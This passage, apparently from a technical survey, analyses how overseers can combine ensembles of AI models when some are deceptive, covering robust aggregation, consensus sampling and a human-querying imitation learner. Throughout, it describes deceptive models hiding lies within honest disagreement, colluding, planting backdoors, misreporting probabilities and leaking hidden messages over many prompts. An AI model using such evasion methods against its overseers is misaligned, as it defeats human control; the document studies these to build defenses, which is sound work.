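The median of seven scores is above 0.5 exactly when at least four of them are. For a yes-or-no decision, taking the median is therefore the same as a majority vote and needs the same 2f + 1 models. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of how well language models give legal advice, uses the median of three AI judges because it follows the majority. If two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the median is 1, whereas the mean is 2/3, a score none of them gave. In the two categories that call for the most professional judgement, switching to the mean would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05.

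Robust averaging offers more than voting when the size of a score matters, for example when an overseer has time to check only the ten riskiest actions out of a thousand. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studied panels of AI judges that score each answer on several qualities. It combined their scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. Unlike a separate median for each quality, the geometric median depends on how each judge's scores fit together, so it can discount a judge whose scores look plausible individually but make no sense in combination.

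They added artificial errors to the scores of 13 models. When a judge's scores jumped at random between extremes, the geometric median was about 19% more accurate than the mean. It was better by orders of magnitude when the false scores were far outside the permitted scale, but a program that rejects impossible scores would also stop those. The errors were scripted, and no judge was trying to get a particular answer accepted. Judges also fail in practice. The smallest judge returned unreadable output for 33% of the multilingual prompts in one benchmark, and the software recorded each failure as a score of zero.

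When nobody is lying, however, the median is a noisier estimate than the mean because it ignores much of the information in the scores. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates that a group of AI monitors that uses the median takes about 1.6 times (π/2) as long to detect a problem as one that uses the mean.

### Lies inside the honest spread

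These rules protect against outliers, but *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) shows that an attacker can get around them by staying close to the honest values. The attacker uses the machines it controls to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates. Those machines then all report the same value, slightly to one side of the mean. Some honest updates are further from the mean, so the false value does not stand out. The shift in each parameter is small, but the attacker can shift all of a network's many parameters in a harmful direction.

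Krum is especially vulnerable because each update is such a long list of numbers that even the best honest one is far from the average in a few places. A false update that is slightly wrong everywhere can be closer to the others overall, and Krum then selects it. By controlling 20% of the machines, Baruch and colleagues halved an image classifier's accuracy. They could also plant a backdoor without reducing the classifier's ordinary accuracy. This result is more worrying because the server would have no reason to look for an attack.

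The seven risk scores show the same effect on a small scale. When the three deceptive models gave 0, the improved version of Krum chose 0.85. If they give 0.76 instead, each has two neighbours at distance zero and a third, the honest 0.82, only 0.06 away. That is a tighter cluster than any honest score has, so Krum chooses 0.76, which is lower than every honest score.

The median is more robust, because three deceptive models can push it no lower than the lowest honest score. An overseer who blocks actions above 0.5 would be safe in this case. But suppose the honest scores were 0.45, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. Three deceptive scores of 0.44 would lower the median to 0.45, and the overseer would allow the action even though the honest average is 0.575. Small distortions matter most in borderline cases, where they are also hardest to distinguish from honest disagreement.

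Newer attacks automate the search for harmful updates that robust rules will accept. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) describes an attack that trades off the harm an update does against how ordinary it looks, and reports that it consistently evaded the robust rules tested. The attack in *Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, 2026) aimed for the dense centre of the honest updates, where Krum is most likely to select an update, and planted backdoors without reducing accuracy on clean data. Both attacks rely on knowing roughly what the honest updates look like. A deceptive model in an ensemble would often have equivalent information, since it could work out the honest score itself.

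### Lies coordinated over many rounds

A bias too small to notice in one round can add up over thousands. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no rule without memory can prevent this. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all start afresh in each round. They can see that some updates are a little low, as some always are, but they have no way to see that the low ones keep coming from the same machines. For a standard class of training problems, the final error of any such rule is at least of the order of

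δσ²/μ,

where δ is the share of liars, σ² is the variance of the honest updates, and μ measures how steeply the error rises away from the best model. More rounds of training do not reduce it.

The remedy is for each machine to send a running average of its updates, known as momentum:

mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁,

where gₜ is the machine's new update and mₜ₋₁ is its previous average. This averages over roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds. Honest noise differs from round to round and mostly cancels, while a consistent bias remains. For example, a bias of half a standard deviation is easy to hide in a single round. Averaged over 100 rounds, the honest noise shrinks to about a tenth of its size, so the same bias is now five standard deviations from the honest mean and the robust rule can deal with it. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training then converges, and in their tests with 25 machines,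 momentum generally improved every robust rule they tried.

An overseer of an ensemble could borrow the idea by recording how far each model's scores tend to fall from the median. This record would expose a model that subtracts 0.03 from every risk score but, like a voting record, would miss one that waits for a valuable opportunity.

Momentum also depends on the same machines being dishonest throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if the dishonest machines can change in every round, convergence is impossible even with memory. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) tested less frequent changes, using 17 machines and making a new random set of eight dishonest at regular intervals. Momentum that averaged over about 100 rounds failed when the set changed every 100 rounds, because a machine that had just become honest was still reporting an average full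 of its earlier false values. Momentum over about ten rounds still worked when the set changed every 20.

Dorfman and colleagues' method, DynaBRO, averages updates within a single round. In most rounds each machine computes only a few updates, but occasionally the server draws a high random number and each computes many. The server applies a robust rule to small and large batches separately and uses the difference between the results to correct the bias. If that difference is suspiciously large, the server drops the correction. The extra computation grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

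The method learns almost as fast as if the liars never changed, as long as they change in no more than about √T of the T rounds, which is on the order of 100 rounds out of 10,000. This is a good guarantee for training, where later rounds can repair the damage from a bad one. It is much weaker for an overseer who approves actions, because a single bad action may be irreversible.

### When honest participants differ

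Momentum removes random noise, but honest machines can also differ for lasting reasons, such as having different data. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) consider a server that receives one very unusual update. It may come from a liar, in which case the server should ignore it, or from an honest machine with rare and valuable data. The server cannot tell which. They proved that the squared gradient, a measure of how far training is from finished, therefore stays at or above the order of

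δζ²,

where ζ² is the variance between honest machines. The limit applies to every method, however long it runs.

Suppose, for example, that three of seven models are deceptive, and that four of the seven give a risk score of 0 and three give 1. If the deceptive models are the three that gave 1, all the honest models agree on 0, so any reasonable rule has to return 0. But the deceptive models may be three of the four that gave 0. Then the honest scores are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.75, but the rule still returns 0 because its inputs are the same.

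In this example the squared error is three times the variance of the honest scores. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, no rule can guarantee a squared error below f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance when f of the n models are liars. That factor is three for three liars in seven, but only one eighth for two in twenty. The best guarantees for actual rules are looser. The paper proves that Krum's squared error is at most about 23 times the honest variance with three liars in seven, a slight improvement on the earlier figure of 24. It also gives the first proof for MultiKrum, which averages several of the updates with the best scores. With two liars in twenty, MultiKrum's factor is 2.6, compared with 6.6 for Krum. Adding honest models therefore helps an overseer a lot here, as it does with voting.

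Lasting differences also allow an attack that uses no unusual updates. In the mimic attack described by Karimireddy and colleagues, every liar copies the same honest machine, which gives that machine's data too much weight. They tried it with five liars among 25 machines, each of which held only some of the digits. The plain mean still reached 93% accuracy, but the median fell to 64% and Krum to 37%. Robust rules can reduce accuracy even without liars. On data in which some digits were rare, the median reached 80% and the mean 99%, because the median treated the machines with rare digits as outliers.

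Their remedy, bucketing, sorts the updates into small random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. The averages differ less from one another than the individual updates do, so the rule discards less of the information in honest updates. With groups of two, the median recovered to 79% under the mimic attack and Krum to 53%. But one liar can corrupt a whole group's average, and *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that groups of two can reduce the tolerable share of liars from a half to a quarter.

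The newest results make the limit more exact. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, split the differences between honest machines into a fixed part, G², and a part that shrinks as training approaches its goal, with a coefficient B². They show that an error of the order of

κG² / (1 − κB²)

is unavoidable in the worst case, where κ is the factor by which the rule multiplies honest variance. Momentum removes a similar term that comes from random noise but leaves this one. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) finds the same split for a newer training method. Large differences also lower the number of liars that any method can survive. According to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), the share can be at most 1/(B² + 2), which is a half when B is 0 and a third when B is 1.

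There are two ways around this problem. If one model can fit all the honest machines' data perfectly, G is zero, the honest updates converge as training goes on, and false updates become easier to detect. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that large networks often fit the data this well. The second way is for the server to test the updates against a small trusted dataset, though many servers don't have one.

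Neither remedy transfers easily to an ensemble of finished models. Their disagreements about a risky action do not shrink across cases, and the overseer usually has no correct answer to compare them with. The limit also conflicts with the advice to make an ensemble as varied as possible, because variety widens the spread of honest answers in which a deceptive model can hide. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), which studies specialist models that each see different evidence, notes that an honest specialist may be the outlier because it saw something the others did not. The three models that found the backdoor in the earlier example were outliers for this reason.

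### What an ensemble can average

Scores fit these methods best because they have an order and a fixed range. If f of 2f + 1 models lie, they cannot push the median outside the range of the honest models' scores. This guarantee holds for each decision separately, without training rounds, memory or the assumption that the same models always lie. Probabilities have the same properties, and an overseer can take the median of the probabilities that models assign to each possible next word.

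Rankings also work. If each model ranks a set of actions by risk, the overseer can look for the order that best agrees with all the rankings. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) measures the robustness of such methods by the smallest share of corrupted votes that can shift the consensus by a given distance. That share depends on how clearly the honest voters prefer one item to another, so a narrow preference is easy to overturn, as it is with scores.

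Plans, code and text have no natural median, and averaging two programs line by line would produce nonsense. A designer could convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and use Krum to pick the one nearest the rest, but this assumes that good answers resemble one another. Honest models may write very different programs, while three deceptive models can submit nearly identical ones and form the tightest cluster. Distance is also a poor guide to danger, since a program with a backdoor may differ from a clean one by a single line.

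One way to avoid this problem is to let models write freely and have others score the results. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), worker models each propose an answer, and evaluators score all of the answers. The system takes the geometric median of each answer's scores to decide which is best. Honest answers no longer have to look alike, and a single good proposal can win. However, a majority of the evaluators must be honest, and the method works only as well as they can judge. Lee and colleagues criticize this kind of filter as brittle when scores vary widely. Scores are likely to vary widely when only some of the honest evaluators notice a subtle backdoor.

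## The case for sampling only what several models would say

Evaluators can only penalize faults they notice, and some may be impossible to notice. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, 2025) gives the examples of a program with a hidden security vulnerability and a picture of a cat that contains a secret message. Steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking content, can be provably hard to detect or remove.

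Kalai, who works at OpenAI, developed consensus sampling with two cryptographers to limit such harms without having to find them. The method relies on the probability that a generative model would produce a given output, which a human could not supply for their own work. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has a definite probability for each, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. If a deceptive model writes a program with a backdoor, that exact program is usually far more probable under the deceptive model than under honest ones. An overseer can therefore refuse to release the program without knowing what is wrong with it.

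### From the median to a sampling rule

The simplest way to combine several models is to pick one at random and use its output, but a deceptive model among three would then get its way a third of the time. Suppose that the overseer instead takes, for every possible output y, the median of the probabilities that the n models give it:

p(y) = median(p₁(y), …, pₙ(y)) / D,

where D is the sum of the medians over all outputs, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. If one model always writes a certain backdoored program and two honest models each write it once in a million times, the median is one in a million.

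Dividing by D raises that figure, by an amount that depends on the overlap between the honest models:

Δ = the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any honest model gives the output.

The overlap Δ is 1 if the honest models have identical distributions and 0 if they have no possible output in common. With an honest majority, each median lies between the lowest and highest honest probabilities, so the sum of the medians, D, is at least Δ. If each of s honest models has a probability ε of producing something unsafe, the combined risk is at most sε/Δ. For two honest models with ε at one in a million and an overlap of 0.2, the combined risk is at most ten in a million.

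Nobody knows an efficient way to sample from this median distribution. The overseer also can't calculate Δ without knowing which models are honest, and so can't tell whether the bound is strong or weak. Consensus sampling avoids both problems. The overseer chooses s, the number of models to assume honest, and R, the number of attempts to allow. A program then does the following:

1. It picks one of the n models at random and draws an output y from it.
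2. It calculates the probability that each of the n models gives y, and sorts these from lowest to highest.
3. It releases y with probability (mean of the s lowest) / (mean of all n).
4. If it does not release y, it discards y and starts again, up to R attempts in all.
5. If no attempt succeeds, it abstains.

The probability of drawing y in step 1 is the mean of all n probabilities, which is also the denominator in step 3. The two cancel, so each attempt releases y with a probability equal to the mean of the s lowest probabilities. A deceptive model can propose its backdoored program more often, but the chance of accepting it falls in proportion.

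The table shows an example with two honest models, one deceptive model and s = 2. The probabilities are rounded.

| Program | Honest model 1 | Honest model 2 | Deceptive model | Released per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| D (has a backdoor) | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 |

### The limits on risk and on hidden messages

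In one attempt, the chance of releasing something unsafe is at most the average risk of any s models, because the s lowest probabilities for an output never have a higher mean than those of s particular models. Over R attempts,

risk ≤ R × (the average risk of the s safest models).

This holds for every possible set of unsafe outputs at once, so nobody has to define what counts as unsafe. It also holds however the other models behave, even if they conspire, and does not need an honest majority. It requires only that s is no higher than the real number of honest models. If two of three models are deceptive and always write program D, but the overseer still assumes s = 2, each attempt releases D half the time.

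Honest mistakes raise the average risk on which the guarantee depends. Kalai says today's models might have a 5% chance of being jailbroken, and with ten attempts the limit on risk would be 50%, too high to be useful. The guarantee is valuable for harms that an honest model would almost never cause. An honest text would decode to a particular 40-bit secret message about once in 2⁴⁰ times, so even 32,000 attempts would leave the risk at about one in 34 million. Accidental security flaws are much more common than that, and consensus sampling does little to prevent them.

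The deceptive models can also pass only a limited amount of information to a reader. If the honest models write R drafts, the deceptive models' entire influence amounts to choosing which draft, if any, the program releases. A choice among R + 1 options conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is about 3.5 bits for ten drafts and 5.7 for fifty.

Both limits apply to a single prompt, so risk and leakage can add up over many prompts. If the risk per prompt is at most ten in a million, the risk over 10,000 prompts could reach 10%. At 3.5 bits per prompt, deceptive models could in principle leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 75 prompts. Consensus sampling grew out of work on copyright, where the same weakness is well known. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) aimed to limit how much more likely a model is to reproduce a protected work than a model that never saw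 it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) points out that this protection holds for one prompt but isn't guaranteed over many.

Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, calculates how soon the protection can run out. The paper's system draws several outputs from a model that has not seen the protected works, and a scoring program picks one. With 64 draws per answer, a scorer that colludes with the user could use up the whole allowance for a typical 50-token passage after 38 queries. Vijayavallabh notes that few public services would accept such a cap on queries. An overseer who runs agents all day would reach it even sooner.

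### How often the ensemble abstains

If each attempt releases an output with probability Z, the program abstains after R attempts with probability (1 − Z)^R, so Z must not be too small.

Suppose f models are deceptive and s = n − f are honest. If f + 1 honest models each give an output a probability of at least m, only s − 1 other models remain. These can't fill all of the s lowest places, so at least one of the s lowest probabilities is m or more, and their mean is at least m/s. Adding this up over all outputs gives Z ≥ Δ/s, and so

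chance of abstaining ≤ (1 − Δ/s)^R,

where Δ is the overlap of whichever f + 1 honest models overlap most. There must be at least f + 1 honest models for this to work, which means n ≥ 2f + 1. Voting has the same limit.

With three models, s = 2 and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R. The example with programs A to D reaches this limit because the deceptive model assigns zero probability to A, the only program that both honest models would readily write.

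| Attempts (R) | Chance of abstaining | Guaranteed limit on risk | Actual risk in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 10 | 35% | 10 in a million | 6.5 in a million |
| 20 | 12% | 20 in a million | 8.8 in a million |
| 50 | 0.5% | 50 in a million | 9.9 in a million |

Raising the limit R from 10 attempts to 50 nearly eliminates abstention but makes the guarantee five times weaker. The actual risk rises much less, because ten in a million released programs have the backdoor whatever R is. A low R therefore makes the ensemble safer only by making it answer less often. The overseer still needs this limit, because Z is unknown in practice and R limits the risk even when Z is tiny.

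### When only one model is honest

Setting s = 1 gives the strongest safety guarantee. The program then compares the lowest of the n probabilities with their mean, and the risk is at most R times that of the safest model. One honest model is enough, even if all the others are deceptive and the overseer does not know which model is honest.

Kalai's remark that "you're in good shape" if one of the models is good is true of safety but not of liveness. A single deceptive model can give zero probability to everything that an honest model would write, and the ensemble then never releases an honest answer, just as one voter can block any proposal when a vote must be unanimous. The same attack works for any s up to half of n, because the deceptive models can make all s of the lowest probabilities zero.

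In the example, lowering s from 2 to 1 prevents the ensemble from releasing program A. It can then release only the backdoored program, which it does about once in a million attempts. This is consistent with the guarantee, but an overseer who uses s = 1 and sees an answer after a long run of abstentions should be suspicious of it.

Models can cause the same problem without trying to. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify users' requests, adding harmful medical advice to the training data for some copies and sound medical advice for others. They ran consensus sampling on groups of four copies with R = 20. With s = 1, the ensemble answered only two of 80 medical questions when one copy was harmful, and only one when two or three were. None of these answers was harmful. With one harmful copy and s =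 3, it answered 78 of the 80, and one answer was harmful.

A less cautious value of s, if correct, can therefore make the method practical. However, the three sound copies were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, so they probably overlapped far more than independently developed models would.

### Overlap in long outputs

Suppose that at each word two honest models have a 99% chance of using the same word, and otherwise each uses a word that the other never would. Their overlap is 37% for a text of 100 words but only 0.004% for 1,000 words. With one deceptive model added and s = 2, the ensemble would need about 32,000 attempts to have an even chance of answering. That many attempts might be acceptable if the danger is a 40-bit hidden message, but hardly if it is a backdoor that an honest model writes once in a million times.

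Real models may do better than this because they can adapt to the text already written. A model that normally uses British spelling may continue in American spelling if the text began that way, so differences do not build up at every word. But small habits can also eliminate overlap. In another test, Narang and colleagues trained one model to begin its answers with "Eagle:" and another with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, even though both models had also learned the same useful behaviour.

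Overlap is much higher for short answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports how often four models from different families all gave the same answer:

| Test | All four agreed | Correct when all agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 85% | 99.5% |
| AIME-2024 (competition mathematics) | 33% | 100% |

On two broader tests of knowledge and reasoning, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, unanimous answers were right only 77% and 70% of the time, because the models shared errors that no rule based on agreement can remove.

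For short answers, though, an overseer hardly needs consensus sampling. If each model approves or rejects an action, the method can release an approval only when more than n − s models approve, which is also the safety condition for an ordinary vote. The method's main advantage over voting is that it can handle free text, but that is usually where the models' outputs overlap least.

One way to increase overlap is to have large models give short hints to a small model that is unlikely to know how to hide a message, and have the small model write the final text. The large models could also check the result. Another way is to multiply the acceptance probability by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1. This produces answers more often, but it weakens the risk guarantee by the same factor and allows L more bits to leak. It may be a reasonable gamble if the deceptive models do not know what the honest ones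 would write, but models with similar training are likely to know.

### Reading the probabilities

The guarantees also require each model's true output probabilities. Suppose the deceptive model in the example always writes program D but reports that it would never do so. The three reported probabilities for D are then one in a million, one in a million and zero. The mean of the two lowest is three quarters of the mean of all three, so the sampling program releases D 75% of the times it draws D. The overseer must therefore get the probabilities from the software that runs each model, not from the model's own reports.

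An overseer can do this with models whose weights it holds. Companies that sell access to a model often reveal the probabilities of only the few most likely next tokens, if any. When Narang and colleagues tried a related method on two such models, the lists from different versions of a model often had no token in common, so one of the researchers' rules abstained far more often. Models that reason at length before answering are also difficult, because the true probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, and nobody can calculate that sum. Treating the reasoning as part of the output would avoid the sum, but the models' outputs would overlap even less.

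### Agreeing one token at a time

A model can't avoid a disputed phrase if the ensemble only accepts or rejects whole texts. Several methods therefore combine the models at every token. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) combines two models so that the text stays about equally likely under both as it grows, which prevents either model from reproducing a passage that only it has memorized. This method reproduced substantially less memorized text than the earlier method it built on.

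Narang and colleagues tested two rules of this kind. The first gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any model gives it, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The second starts from the probabilities of the base model from which all the copies were trained. It changes a token's probability only if every copy moved it in the same direction, and then makes the smallest of those changes.

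The second rule answered every medical question. It gave 3, 4 and 3 harmful answers out of 80 as the number of harmful copies rose from one to three. A looser rule, which needed support from only three of the four copies, gave 1, 13 and 36 harmful answers.

These results are much better than abstaining on nearly everything, but they depend heavily on the base model. In a test with five harmful copies and one sound one, the first rule gave 22 harmful answers out of 320, the second gave five, and the base model alone gave three. The second rule does well partly because it falls back on the base model, which is safe, whenever the copies disagree. An overseer who suspects that the base model is deceptive could not rely on this protection.

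The token rules also do not preserve the guarantee for whole texts. In the example of two models that agree on 99% of words, the first rule multiplies the probabilities by 1/0.99 at every word. Over 1,000 words, this can make a given text about 23,000 times as likely as either model would make it. Narang and colleagues did not test sources that adapted to the rule, as a deceptive model might.

### A version that always answers

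*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) treats frequent abstention as a failure of liveness and proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which does not abstain. The method makes the same R attempts but keeps the rejected outputs. If every attempt fails, it takes the s rejected outputs that had the highest chance of acceptance. For each of these outputs, it adds up the n − s highest probabilities the models assigned, and it releases the output with the largest total.

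The experiments used simulated models. Honest models had output distributions based on small Qwen models, and unsafe models had altered versions of those distributions. The main measure, the "safe rate", is the share of runs that ended in an answer from an honest model, so an abstention lowers it as much as an answer from an unsafe model does. The last column below is the share of runs that ended in neither a safe answer nor an abstention.

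| Setting | Method | Answer from an honest model | Abstained | Answer from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe minority | Reliable version | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| Half unsafe | Reliable version | 81.5% | 0% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
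| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The reliable version gave far more answers, and a larger share of them came from honest models. But the number of answers from unsafe models roughly doubled, both with an unsafe minority and under collusion. That makes it a worse choice for an overseer who has a harmless fallback when the program abstains. Counting answers by the model that wrote them is also a poor test of consensus sampling, which does not guarantee which model wrote an output. An unsafe model can write a harmless text, and the program may release it because honest models would have written it too.

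The safety proof has a more serious problem. It shows that

risk ≤ R × μ + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where μ is the average risk of the honest models and ρ is the chance that the final choice among rejected outputs is unsafe. The paper argues that the second term is negligible because Z is above zero and R can grow. But (1 − Z)^R is roughly e^(−RZ), which is small only if R is much larger than 1/Z. For the 1,000-word texts above, Z is about 0.00002, so with 50 attempts the supposedly negligible factor is 99.9%.

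In the paper's own experiments, ordinary consensus sampling abstained in 72% of runs with an unsafe minority. The reliable version begins with the same attempts, so its final step must have decided about the same share of runs.

That step can also favour a deceptive model. In the example with programs A to D, suppose all ten attempts fail and the rejected outputs include A and D. With n = 3 and s = 2, the method compares the highest probability that any model gave each output. This is 0.2 for A and 1 for D, so the method releases D, the backdoored program. Ten attempts fail 35% of the time, and the final step then nearly always picks D. The risk of releasing D is therefore about one in three, compared with 6.5 in a million if the ensemble abstains instead. This result requires the honest models to give each other's top programs even lower probabilities than the backdoored one, which is plausible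 for long texts with almost no overlap.

The paper adds a feedback step. When somebody later finds that an output was unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave that output the highest probability and stops drawing from it on similar tasks. In the simulations, this identified unsafe models with about 90% accuracy. It can't help with harms that nobody can detect, which were the reason for consensus sampling.

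A better final step could not fully solve the problem. For any method that always answers, without information about which s models are honest, the best possible guarantee is a risk of 1/Z times the average risk of those s models. With Z at 0.00002, that is a factor of almost 50,000. Consensus sampling also makes the best possible trade between abstention and this worst-case guarantee, so an overseer who needs a stronger guarantee has to accept more abstentions and decide how to handle them, for instance by passing them to a human.

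## The case for asking a human when models disagree

If a human decides the cases an ensemble abstains on, each answer also shows which models were wrong. An overseer can then give those models less influence, so the ensemble needs to ask less often. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) turns this idea into an algorithm and proves safety guarantees for it.

Their system, an imitator, learns to act as a particular human would and can hand any decision back to that human. It holds many candidate models of the human, each assigning a probability to every action the human might take next. One candidate is right, but the overseer doesn't know which. Others may be mistaken, and some may be deceptive, predicting the human correctly until a false prediction would do the most damage.

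Earlier proofs about imitation assumed that the world restarts, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues assume that it never restarts, so the imitator has to be safe while it is still learning.

### How the imitator decides when to ask

Each candidate starts with a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. At every step, the imitator does the following:

1. If the human has just answered a query, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that answer. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1.
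2. It ranks the candidates by weight and keeps those that weigh at least α times as much as themselves and all higher-ranked candidates together. The overseer chooses α, and a lower α keeps more candidates.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept candidate gives it.
4. It queries the human with the probability left over, and the human then chooses the action.

If pᵢ(a) is the probability that candidate i gives to action a, the chance of a query is

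θ = 1 − (the sum, over all actions a, of the lowest pᵢ(a)).

Suppose the imitator has kept three candidates and there are two possible actions.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Action B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Query the human | | | | 0.6 |

This is consensus sampling with s = 1 and a single attempt, except that the imitator queries a human instead of abstaining. In consensus sampling, one deceptive model could block every output forever, but here the human's answers count against it. Suppose the three candidates start with equal weights, α is 0.001, and the human picks A each time this choice comes up.

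| Answers so far | Weight of 1 | Weight of 2 | Weight of 3 | Chance of a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.071 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.570 | 0.419 | 0.012 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.613 | 0.386 | 0.0018 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.649 | 0.350 | 0.0003 | 10% |

After the fourth answer, candidate 3 falls below the threshold and drops out. The lowest probabilities among the remaining candidates are then 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, which leaves a 0.1 probability of a query.

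A deceptive candidate would not lose weight gradually like this, because it agrees with the right candidate until it tries to cause harm. But it can only do harm by predicting something the human would not do. Suppose it assigns probability one to the human making a particular bank transfer, and the right candidate assigns probability zero. Every possible action then gets probability zero from at least one candidate, so the imitator always asks the human. When the human refuses the transfer, the deceptive candidate's weight drops to zero. One query is enough to stop one deception, though candidates that deceive at different times can force many more queries.

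### What the theorems guarantee

The right candidate has to stay in the kept set. If its prior weight is w, Cohen and colleagues prove that

P(the right candidate is always kept) ≥ 1 − α/w.

If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the chance of ever losing it is at most one in a thousand.

The reciprocal of the right candidate's weight starts at 1/w. On average it never rises as answers come in, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. As long as it stays below 1/α, the weight is above α, and step 2 always keeps the candidate because the combined weight in that step can't exceed 1.

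As long as the right candidate is in the set, the lowest probability that any candidate assigns to an action is no higher than the human's own probability of taking it. So when the imitator acts without asking the human, it never does something the human would never do. More generally, if the human's probability of doing something bad is at most ε in any situation, the probability that the imitator does it without asking during T steps is at most Tε.

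The limit on queries uses the chance of a query at each step, θₜ:

expected value of (θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + …) ≤ C, where C = N(24/w + 12)/α³

and N is the number of possible actions. An endless sum of cubes can stay finite only if queries become rarer and rarer. The total number of queries may still be unlimited.

Sequences of actions are harder to control than single ones, because querying the human can make an action more likely. Suppose the human in the first table is candidate 1, who picks B 30% of the time. The imitator picks B by itself with probability 0.3. It also queries with probability 0.6, and the human then picks B 30% of the time, which adds 0.18 and brings the total to 0.48. Each step can multiply an action's probability by up to 1 + θ, and these factors compound over the sequence.

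Cohen and colleagues limit the damage with a theorem they call "Preserving Unlikeliness". If an event has probability P when the human acts for all t steps, then its probability with the imitator, while the right candidate is kept, is at most

t²C / (ln(t²C / 27P))³,

apart from a small correction to the denominator. The world must also respond to an action in the same way whether the human or the imitator chose it. As P approaches zero, so does the limit, so events that are extremely unlikely under the human remain unlikely under the imitator.

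However, the limit falls very slowly. C is always above 72, and even at 72 the theorem gives no information about an event over 1,000 steps unless the human's chance of causing it is below about one in 10¹⁸⁰. The simple limit of Tε is much more useful for an overseer who approves actions one at a time.

### A test with half a million candidates

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a toy problem about a travel agent with three clients. When a client needs a restaurant, the agent decides whether it should have plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. For each of the 12 pairs of client and feature, the agent says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 candidate models of the agent.

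A client quits if the recommendations so far are over 100 times more likely under some other pattern of tastes than under their own. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits after a single recommendation of a restaurant without one.

With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made an average of 487 queries in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. No client needed a restaurant in about five eighths of the steps, so the imitator queried on about 4% of the roughly 12,300 recommendations. It was also cautious, as designed. After 1,000 steps of one run, the probabilities that the kept candidates gave to one combination of features for one client ranged from 11% to 44%, and the imitator used the lowest.

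The theorem guarantees far less than this. If all candidates start with equal weight, C is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this problem. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and do not know whether a better proof could reduce it. But none of the half million candidates in the run was deceptive. Each had fixed probabilities, so ordinary decisions were enough to expose the wrong ones. The run shows that the method can learn quickly from an honest but uncertain set of candidates, which is easier than what an overseer would face.

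### What replaces the honest majority

Voting and the median both fail when deceptive models outnumber honest ones. The imitator can work even if only one of half a million candidates is right, because every candidate it keeps can block an action, and the human then settles the dispute. Any counting rule needs information beyond the votes, as He and Yu showed, and the human's answers supply it.

Instead of a majority, the overseer needs the right candidate to be in the collection and needs to know roughly its prior weight, w. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. If α is too high, the right candidate may drop out, and the rest could agree on something terrible without triggering a query. If α is too low, the imitator queries too often. Since α has to be below w, the limit on the number of queries grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴ as w shrinks.

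There is no general method for estimating w, and it may be tiny. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the prior weight of a correct model of a human at probably less than 2 to the power of −10¹⁴ in a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Michael Cohen's post introducing the algorithm. A weight that small would make the guarantees useless.

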